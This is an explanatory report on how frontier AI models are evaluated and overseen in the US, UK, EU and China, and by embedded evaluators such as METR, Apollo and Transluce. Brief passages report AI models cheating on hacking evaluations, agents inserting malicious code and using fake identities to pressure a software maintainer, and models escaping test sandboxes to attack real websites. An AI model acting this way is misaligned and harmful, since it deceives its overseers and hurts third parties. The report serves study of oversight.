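Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The nonprofit can read models' raw reasoning, a large number of transcripts and selected internal tests. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each staff member involved and pays for the computing, while Transluce accepts no fee. If the two disagree over access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the full report, including anything left out of the public version.

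Transluce says that this is not employee-like access. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role closely resembles contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree the programme falls far short of the promise. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which may well be true, since those commitments were less demanding than Altman's pledge.

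A company that can't veto a report can still influence it by choosing which training run the evaluators study and which documents they see. Under Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, its staff may not publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI could therefore keep an awkward fact out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, so readers will know where to be sceptical. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential. Transluce will likewise report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

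### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October 2026, five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, METR released a review of one section of Anthropic's report on catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic had published the 186-page report in August, covering the period up to 15 July. The section concerned "misalignment in high-stakes settings", the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions where the consequences could be catastrophic. Anthropic had rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, although it thought the evidence could still support the lower rating. At the time, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally.

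METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It put much less weight on two other arguments a developer can make: that its training has made a model trustworthy, and that its safeguards would catch a model that misbehaved. METR's agreement therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and offers little reassurance about more capable ones, because those models will not have the same limits.

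METR was more critical of the evidence. It judged that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and it wasn't sure that the methods behind the report would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This last finding is a strong argument for letting evaluators see unredacted material. Someone who had read only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring, and no amount of further testing of the released models would have corrected the mistake. Redaction also means that the public has to rely on METR's account of what the examples contain.

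### Goodwill, leaks and too few evaluators

A month before the review, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it isn't independent, has too few staff, and has only such authority over Anthropic as Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with similarly close ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

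The October review weakens the charge about independence, because an evaluator anxious to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have published it. But it doesn't address the point about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. The Code requires a company to justify a release without outside evaluation, which helps somewhat, but it doesn't require the company to keep an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

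Evaluators can also depend on developers financially. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Developers would all pay into a pooled fund, so no evaluator would have to please a single client. The Code forbids financial dependence but not payment. A fee that hardly matters to a large consulting firm could keep a small nonprofit running, so the same contract might compromise the nonprofit's independence but not the firm's. Donations are an alternative for evaluators that can attract them. METR, for example, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026.

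Companies worry more about leaks. Charnock and colleagues accept that an evaluator with deep access could learn how to get around a model's safeguards, work out parts of its design, or carry knowledge from one developer to a competitor. They propose remedies drawn largely from other industries. The model can stay on the company's servers while evaluators work through a controlled connection, accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record who opened which file. These measures would probably prevent most accidental leaks, though some of the newer privacy tools are still too slow for large models. One evaluator, METR, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

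Outside tests can also be dangerous. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models ran without their usual hacking safeguards, as such tests require. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. The Code's list of qualifications for evaluators covers protecting information but doesn't mention the ability to keep a model contained, which seems at least as important as a PhD for tests like these.

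The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives it a rare basis for comparison but also means that anything it overlooks could affect both assessments. The shortage also makes it easier for a provider to use the Code's exemption for those that search for an evaluator and fail to find one. More money would help, as would common standards that save evaluators from negotiating every contract from scratch. Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose: the system, its tools, the methods used to bring out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results.

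Developers and evaluators disagree on some terms of testing. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to defend when the finding is that the company's own tests are poor.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around claims. The developer makes a specific statement about safety, and the evaluator tries to verify or refute it and publishes the result. One claim in Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would refute it, whereas almost no finding could refute a statement that the company takes safety seriously. Apollo warns that even good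 assessments may achieve little if they have little influence on a company's decisions. Under the Code, the provider decides whether to go ahead, but it must tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' input influenced that decision.

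## Testing by governments before release

Governments can test AI using classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, and sometimes have the power to stop a release, both of which private evaluators usually lack. The United Kingdom, the United States and China have arrangements for testing AI before the public can use it. The EU's AI Office can also evaluate models, but as one of its enforcement powers rather than as a routine step before release.

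| | United Kingdom | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer hands over | Early access to the model, sometimes with safeguards removed | Early access to the model and a list of proposed first customers | Its own safety assessment, with the test questions it used |
| What the tests cover | Hacking, chemistry and biology, and the strength of safeguards | Mainly hacking, against a classified threshold | 31 kinds of harmful or unreliable content |
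| Time | Agreed case by case; less than a week for one model in 2025 | Up to 30 days before selected partners get the model | Months, by one company's account |
| What the government can do with the result | Advise the developer and publish findings | Nothing under the June 2026 order, but it has used export controls | Refuse the filing, which keeps the service from the public |

### British testing by agreement

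The UK set up the body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. At a summit at Bletchley Park that year, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models. No law requires this, so the institute negotiates access to each model, and a developer can release a model even if it dislikes the findings.

By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models. That total includes models already on sale, so it doesn't show how often developers submitted a model before release. The tests measure hacking skills, knowledge of chemistry and biology that could help someone make a weapon, and how well safeguards hold up.

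When the UK's AI Security Institute tested publicly available models in April 2024, even basic jailbreaks got past their safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported in December 2025 that safeguards were improving, although testers had found a way past those of every system they tested. In one comparison of two models released six months apart, experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak, which works on a very wide range of forbidden requests, in the earlier model. They took more than seven hours in the later one, which is still feasible for a determined attacker.

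Developers use the UK AI Security Institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. OpenAI gave an example in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). In May 2025, the institute began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The agent launched about two months later, which left time to fix weaknesses before release. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model without some protections, and the written reasoning of its monitoring system. The institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing the product and training its filters further.

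In 2026 AISI has also run test attacks on the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. In July, it reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Testers therefore have to study how a model reached its answer before they trust the score, as with OpenAI's protein test.

Government testers can also lose control of a test. During routine AISI testing in the summer of 2026, agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to approve it, according to *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026).

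Such incidents have revived the question of whether testing should be a legal duty. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation. A legal duty would help most by giving testers more time, since the institute got only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had no power to insist on more. But companies might be slower to volunteer the kind of material OpenAI handed over if the body receiving it could fine them.

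### CAISI and the executive order of June 2026

The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the federal standards agency. It also tests by agreement with developers. In 2025, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and tested it again after release. In the second round, it found two flaws that could let an attacker take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI reported that the attack worked about half the time and that the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

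CAISI's findings may now be harder for outsiders to see. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, writes that a body affiliated with the Commerce Department was reportedly told to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The description fits CAISI. CAISI has still taken part in at least one published evaluation in 2026, a joint assessment with AISI of the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

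The executive order of 2 June 2026 instead gives the central decision to an intelligence agency. The director of the National Security Agency consults several other officials and determines which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process for measuring hacking ability. NIST advises on the design of the process, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

The order then describes three steps, all of them voluntary:

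1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will get early access.

The order's 30 days end at release to the partners, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days. Some summaries, including King & Spalding's *White House issues executive order on AI innovation and security*, instead describe the 30 days as ending at public release. If government testers find something alarming, nothing in the order allows them to stop the release or requires the developer to fix the problem.

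The framework that sets out the details is unpublished, but Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports what people briefed on it in August 2026 said it contained. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies conduct the review. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, which makes the results more relevant to the final product but leaves less time to fix problems.

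### Two models withdrawn and a third held back

Ten days after the order, the US government used other means to force two models off the market. Anthropic had recently launched Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with reduced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. In the weeks before the launch, the government, AISI and private testers had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards. Together with Anthropic's own teams, they spent thousands of hours on the tests. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

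At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under export control law, which restricts the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched the models off for all customers.

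The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. It found that other public models could detect them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

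The government did not publish the directive, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of the evidence. The concern may have been more serious than the company knew. But Fable 5 had already been through government testing, which evidently did not guarantee that the government would leave it on the market.

OpenAI had planned to make its next model, GPT-5.6, generally available on 26 June. At the government's request, it released the model that day only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it didn't believe such a process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In a notice quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on its models and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. According to reports on 8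 July, the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, has made the fullest case that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. His article for the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), calls the system "de facto" licensing. In a longer version for the Center, he argues that the government's steps together create a licence, though no single step does. The administration sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it first and decides when the public may have it. After what happened to Anthropic, a company that receives a "request" has good reason to treat it as an order.

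Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and court review. Conner worries that without rules to limit its discretion, an administration could, for example, name one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's.

Critics on the right made a similar argument earlier. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that events had confirmed its author's prediction that the order's voluntary programme was really a system of compulsory approval.

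The administration rejects this reading. It can point to the order's disclaimer of licensing, and the White House has said in a social media post that it does not oversee AI models, because doing so would chill free speech and innovation. The America First Policy Institute, which is sympathetic to the administration, points out that companies were already giving vetted defenders early access to models with strong hacking abilities. In its view, the order only standardises this practice and gives the government earlier knowledge of upcoming models.

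Another objection to the word "licensing" is legal. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits for AI models without a statute authorizing them, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. That may be true of a formal permit system, but export control law already gives the government power over particular models, with criminal penalties for violations. Courts also have little to review when a company agrees to a government request.

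The events of June and July suggest that the critics are mostly right about the pressure, but the word "licence" in one respect overstates what developers get. A licence permits its holder to proceed. Anthropic took part in government testing and launched its model, but lost it anyway. The government can ask a developer to wait, and can perhaps approve a release, but no published rule limits its freedom to change its mind.

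### A framework the government won't publish

The White House briefed selected companies on the finished framework on 4 August 2026. Those not invited stayed "in the dark", according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and said the document is still evolving. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework's release, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026).

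Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October, the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the reply. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government says that disclosing material it has classified could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cites the confidentiality of internal deliberations and a law on sharing cybersecurity information.

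The index lists 28 messages to AI companies, nearly all of them emails, identifying trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The government drew the names from confidential customer lists that it had received for national security purposes. The messages date from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release, to 17 September, so officials were clearing customers more than a month before they finished the framework. The government cited a draft executive order from May, which it is also withholding, as the legal authority for the scheme.

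Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. That distinction seems right, because developers could use a published hacking test to train their models to score well, and attackers could learn from it what to look for. Publishing who conducts the review, how long it can last and how a company can appeal would carry little of that risk.

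### Chinese filing and its pass marks

China publishes its pass marks for AI safety tests. Its Interim Measures of 2023 require AI services to complete a filing and a safety assessment, and the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 supplies methods for the assessment. The "T" in the standard's name marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, and its appendix of test methods is labelled "for reference". But filing is compulsory, and a service that can't complete it can't lawfully open to the public. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, describes this as a government veto over AI products.

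Magpie is an invented example of a text-only chatbot that answers the Chinese public in Chinese. Its provider starts by building question banks. Under the standard from the Standardization Administration of China, the main bank must have at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Seventeen of these concern discrimination and political or other banned content, such as inciting separatism or promoting violence, and each needs at least 50 questions. The other 14, which include disclosing trade secrets, invading privacy and giving grossly inaccurate answers, need at least 20 each. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider can distribute the remaining 870 questions as it likes.

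Magpie also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that it should refuse, and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroes, so a chatbot can't pass by avoiding every sensitive subject. The provider must update all three banks at least monthly. It must also keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly.

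The provider then draws questions at random from the banks and puts them to Magpie. It uses the minimum sample sizes:

| Check | Sample | Required result | Magpie's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% | 930 (93%) | Pass |
| Answers free of the 31 risks, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 90% | 951 (95.1%) | Pass |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% | 288 (96%) | Pass |
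| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% | 18 (6%) | Fail |

Magpie wrongly refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer, and the limit is 15. The standard requires every result to meet its mark, so Magpie fails this part of the assessment. The provider retrains the model to refuse less often and tests it again. Magpie now wrongly refuses 13 questions, but it also refuses fewer of the questions it should refuse, 286, down from 288. The minimum is 285, so it passes.

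The training data must also pass checks. The provider may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", the standard's term for content that carries any of 29 listed risks. After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items, and 96% of them must be clean. Software also checks at least a tenth of all the data, and 98% of that sample must be clean. The provider has to assess the model's safety again after an important update.

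### What fixed numbers gain and lose

Magpie's provider could run the whole procedure before approaching an official, and it knew which result had failed and by how much. Anthropic, by contrast, learned what the US government expected of Fable 5 from a letter that arrived on a Friday evening without details. Small companies also get the same information as large ones when the numbers are published, although Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the organisations that helped draft these numbers.

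The main loss is in coverage, because the 90% pass mark applies to all 31 risks combined. The hiring program Shortlist had the same problem with its age groups. Suppose Magpie gives a discriminatory answer every time someone asks about older people, and answers everything else well. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in the bank concern age discrimination, about 25 will appear in a sample of 1,000, so Magpie will score about 97.5% and pass. It could fail every question on four risks with that many questions each and still score about 90%.

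The list of 31 risks also has no specific entry for help with biological weapons, skill at hacking or a model that escapes its developer's control, the dangers that British and American testers care most about. A question about making a weapon could come under a general heading for illegal content, but the standard includes no test of how much the model would help.

The monthly updates keep the questions current while the pass marks stay fixed, which is a sensible way to stop a numerical rule from going out of date. But the provider writes the questions, and the numbers don't control how difficult they are. The same model could score 95% on its provider's easy questions and 80% on a competitor's.

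Officials can make up for some of this by asking models their own questions, but this makes the process less clear. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024, before the present standard, that Chinese regulators were testing models' answers themselves. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the process had taken months. Companies may also do less than the standard requires where officials don't check. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say in a note to their English translation of the standard that it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter requirements, given the fierce competition among its AI developers.

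## Compliance checks: documentation, conformity assessment and audit

Officials and auditors who check a company's AI tests usually weren't present for them, so they have to start from the company's records. They can check whether the required document exists, whether staff did what it describes, and whether the safeguard works.

Suppose an auditor visits the provider of Shortlist, the invented hiring program. The auditor quickly finds the company's signed and dated procedure, which requires a test for wrongful rejections before every change to the scoring. The version history shows 12 changes in the past year, but the files contain only nine test reports, so staff skipped the test three times. The auditor then repeats the latest test with applications the provider has never seen. Shortlist wrongly rejects 18% of qualified applicants aged 55 or over, above the company's limit of 10%.

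An auditor who had asked only for the document would have passed the company. Comparing the reports with the version history requires access to internal records, and repeating the test requires the program, suitable data and someone who can judge the result. AI rules differ widely in how much of this work they require and who must do it.

### How a hiring tool's provider checks itself

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements, before it goes on sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider of a hiring tool carries out this check alone, under a procedure called internal control. Providers do the same for most other sensitive uses, including education and law enforcement. The rules for hiring apply from December 2027, so Shortlist's provider has a year to prepare.

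It must first decide whether its product is high-risk at all. The Act exempts a system in a sensitive area if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. A program that converts CVs to a common format might qualify. Shortlist doesn't, because employers reject people on the strength of its score. The provider then has six things to do:

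1. Write the technical documentation. This covers the program's purpose and design, its training data, the arrangements for human oversight, the known risks, and the test results, with dated and signed reports.
2. Set up a quality management system. Written procedures assign responsibility for design, testing, data, incidents and contact with the authorities.
3. Carry out the self-assessment. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* lists three checks: that the quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the program does too, judging by the technical documentation, and that the actual development process and the plans for monitoring after sale match that documentation.
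4. Sign a declaration of conformity, which makes the provider responsible for the program's compliance, and keep it with the documentation for ten years.
5. Add the CE marking, the letters that show a product meets EU rules. Software can carry it in digital form.
6. Register the program in an EU database that the public can search.

The self-assessment checks whether the documents exist and whether staff followed them, but it doesn't require a new test, so the provider judges whether Shortlist works from results already in its own file. The version of Shortlist that wrongly rejected 24% of older applicants still met a 10% limit for all applicants combined. If the provider had chosen that limit, its procedures, documents and results would all be consistent. An authority could later object that the provider had overlooked bias against older people, but only after asking for the file. A rejected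 applicant can read in the database what Shortlist is for, but can't see the test results.

The provider may also lack information for its own file. If Shortlist runs on another company's model, the Act requires a written agreement on the information and technical access that Shortlist's provider needs. Testing for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally restricts. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the July amendments, which let providers use such data to find and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic data, would be adequate. Providers may not pass the data on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias, if not sooner. Smaller companies may also use a simplified documentation form, which the European Commission must design.

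A substantial modification of the program requires a new assessment. If the program keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial. The Commission can also start requiring an outside check for hiring tools, but it must first consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether there are enough qualified checkers.

### What an outside body examines

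A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. Among the sensitive uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, may need assessment by a notified body. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards can choose to assess its system itself. Until those standards exist, the provider must use a notified body unless the Commission has issued substitute rules and the provider follows them.

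The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out the procedure. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it hasn't filed the same application with another. The body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the data used for training and testing. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. It can inspect the trained model and its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, only after other reasonable means have failed.

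The body then issues a certificate, or refuses one and gives detailed reasons. If the training data was the problem, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the body carries out periodic audits, can visit the premises, and decides whether planned changes need a new assessment. The checker can answer all three questions through this procedure, but scholars have criticised the fact that the provider chooses the body and has a contract with it.

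The laws on regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, set the procedures for checking any AI in them. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own name, mapped which procedures apply to which products. Several of the procedures include no audit of the company's quality management, so an inspector might examine a prototype thoroughly without asking how the company will control later software updates. The July amendments, which took effect ten days after the article came out, seem to close this gap by adding an assessment of quality management and periodic audits.

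Another gap is that AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product already needs an outside check under the rules for that type of product. A manufacturer can therefore add AI to an exempt product without triggering the AI Act's high-risk rules, even if the AI makes the product more dangerous. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical software whose output could lead to a fatal decision. Such software can fall into the highest risk class for medical devices and still need no outside check, because the law requires one only for implantable custom-made devices in that class. The EU's machinery regulation covers part of the gap by requiring outside checks for safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning.

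The supply of notified bodies is also a problem. A national authority must verify each one and report it to the European Commission and the other EU countries, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* page explains for Germany. The Commission then adds it to a public list. When the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in November 2025, it cited delays in designating these bodies as one difficulty. A month earlier, an association of medical-device assessors had warned of a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices, according to Taylor's *Euro Roundup* (2025).

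The July amendments let organisations apply once for authorisation to carry out assessments under several laws, where those laws allow it. Bodies that already assess regulated products can also assess the AI in them if an authority has verified their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for such products begin to apply. These measures should ease the shortage of assessment bodies, but they won't by themselves increase the number of people who can examine a neural network.

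### The model report

For the most capable general-purpose models, the main document is the model report, which a provider that has signed the Code of Practice sends to the AI Office. The text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute sets these deadlines:

| What the provider sends | When the AI Office must have it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within five business days of the company's final approval, which must come at least two weeks before release |
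| Model report | By the day of release |
| Model report, if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith | Up to 15 business days late, with an interim report in the meantime |
| Updated model report | Within five business days of the company's final approval, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions |

The report describes the model and how the company wants it to behave, including its system prompt. It gives the relevant test results and explains how the testers obtained them. It also describes all the safeguards and their limitations. For the next six months, it outlines the techniques the company plans to use and how its next models may differ.

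In the central part of the report, the company must justify in detail why the risks of going ahead are acceptable, identify foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it reached its decision. Larch, the fictional model, scored 33% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the danger tier began at 40%. If its provider had chosen a safety margin of 5 points, it could write that its justification would fail if users found tools that raised the score to 35%, because adding the margin would bring it to 40%. If that happened a month after release, the provider would have to update the report, regardless of the six-month schedule. Requiring companies to state such conditions in advance is useful because it makes it harder for them to explain the conditions away later.

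The interim report contains these reasons but doesn't have to include the test results. If Larch's provider uses the full 15 business days, customers will have had the model for three weeks before the AI Office can compare the reasons with the test results. This part of the Code doesn't require the office to approve the report before the model's release.

The provider must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These samples help officials check whether a score means what the company claims. For example, OpenAI discovered from transcripts that its model had been inferring the answer format in a protein test. But five samples can easily miss such a fault. If it affected one transcript in ten, the chance of seeing it would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If it affected one in a hundred, the chance would be about 5%, and officials would need about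 300 samples for a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for a larger set, so the five samples are most useful as grounds for requesting more.

At least once a year, the provider assesses whether it followed its own framework and records any departures and the reasons for them. It must also keep detailed records of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the Office's enforcement powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That may be enough to read reports from the 5 to 15 providers the Code's drafters expected, but repeating the tests would take far more work.

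### What California makes developers publish

California's SB 53 relies more on public scrutiny. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include details such as the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

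| | EU model report | California transparency report, large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | The AI Office | Anyone |
| Evidence | Relevant test results, with samples | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| What the company may remove | Only what national security law requires | Trade secrets and details that could endanger security or public safety |
| Public version | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The report itself |

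Large developers must also review their safety frameworks every year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. Outsiders can therefore at least see when a company has weakened the framework that California enforces.

SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. If a company publishes "we tested every model before release," the Attorney General can compare that claim with the company's internal records. The prohibition doesn't cover good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. A company can also reduce its legal risk by writing in general terms, which makes its report less useful to readers.

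### Federal agencies that check their own AI

The US government has separate rules for the AI its own agencies use. The Office of Management and Budget issued them in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21, which replaced the 2024 rules on notice and opt-outs. The new rules are strictest for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety.

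An agency that wants to use AI to recommend which disability claims to deny must first test the system under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, likely effects and costs. Someone in the agency who didn't work on the system has to review it, and an official has to accept the remaining risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, keep a human accountable, offer people an appeal where appropriate, and seek feedback from users. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow these practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

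An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to the Office of Management and Budget and reconsider it every year. The agency must also publish a summary. Small, time-limited pilot projects can be exempt too.

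Published waivers let outsiders see which protections an agency has set aside, which is more than the EU's self-assessment for hiring tools offers. But an agency with no waivers may have complied fully, or may have decided that its systems aren't high-impact, a decision the memorandum also leaves to the agency. An outsider would need the impact assessment or the test results to tell which, and agencies don't have to publish either.

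### Scoring companies from public evidence

When no authority checks whether a company keeps its promises, researchers can compare them with what the company discloses. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing by outsiders and protecting model weights, the files containing a trained model's parameters. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into a scoring guide and applied it to 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was slightly above 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

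A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company could have excellent security without disclosing it, and some secrecy about security is sensible, so the score is a better measure of disclosure than of protection. It still identifies a weakness in the commitments, because outsiders can't check whether a company has kept a promise if there is no public evidence.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* also rates the quality of companies' practices. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on eight companies from public sources and a company survey, and sorted it into 35 indicators. Independent experts then graded the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received grades in the D range. Experts can recognise a weak safety plan that a checklist would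 accept, but another panel might give different grades.

Disclosure of training data is particularly poor. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they trained on, using a template from the Commission. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, written before enforcement began, reports that Hugging Face had published detailed templates while leading commercial developers offered only broad descriptions. Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* also found that training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed both the questions and the group of companies, so the fall doesn't show that each company became more secretive.

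### When a good score hides a problem

Even with access to test results, a checker can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable setups that differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples. Accuracy against human-assigned labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the setup.

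If the same thing happened with Shortlist, two versions could be equally accurate but reject different people. An auditor who checked only overall accuracy would treat them as interchangeable, even though an applicant could miss out on a job because of a setting nobody thought important.

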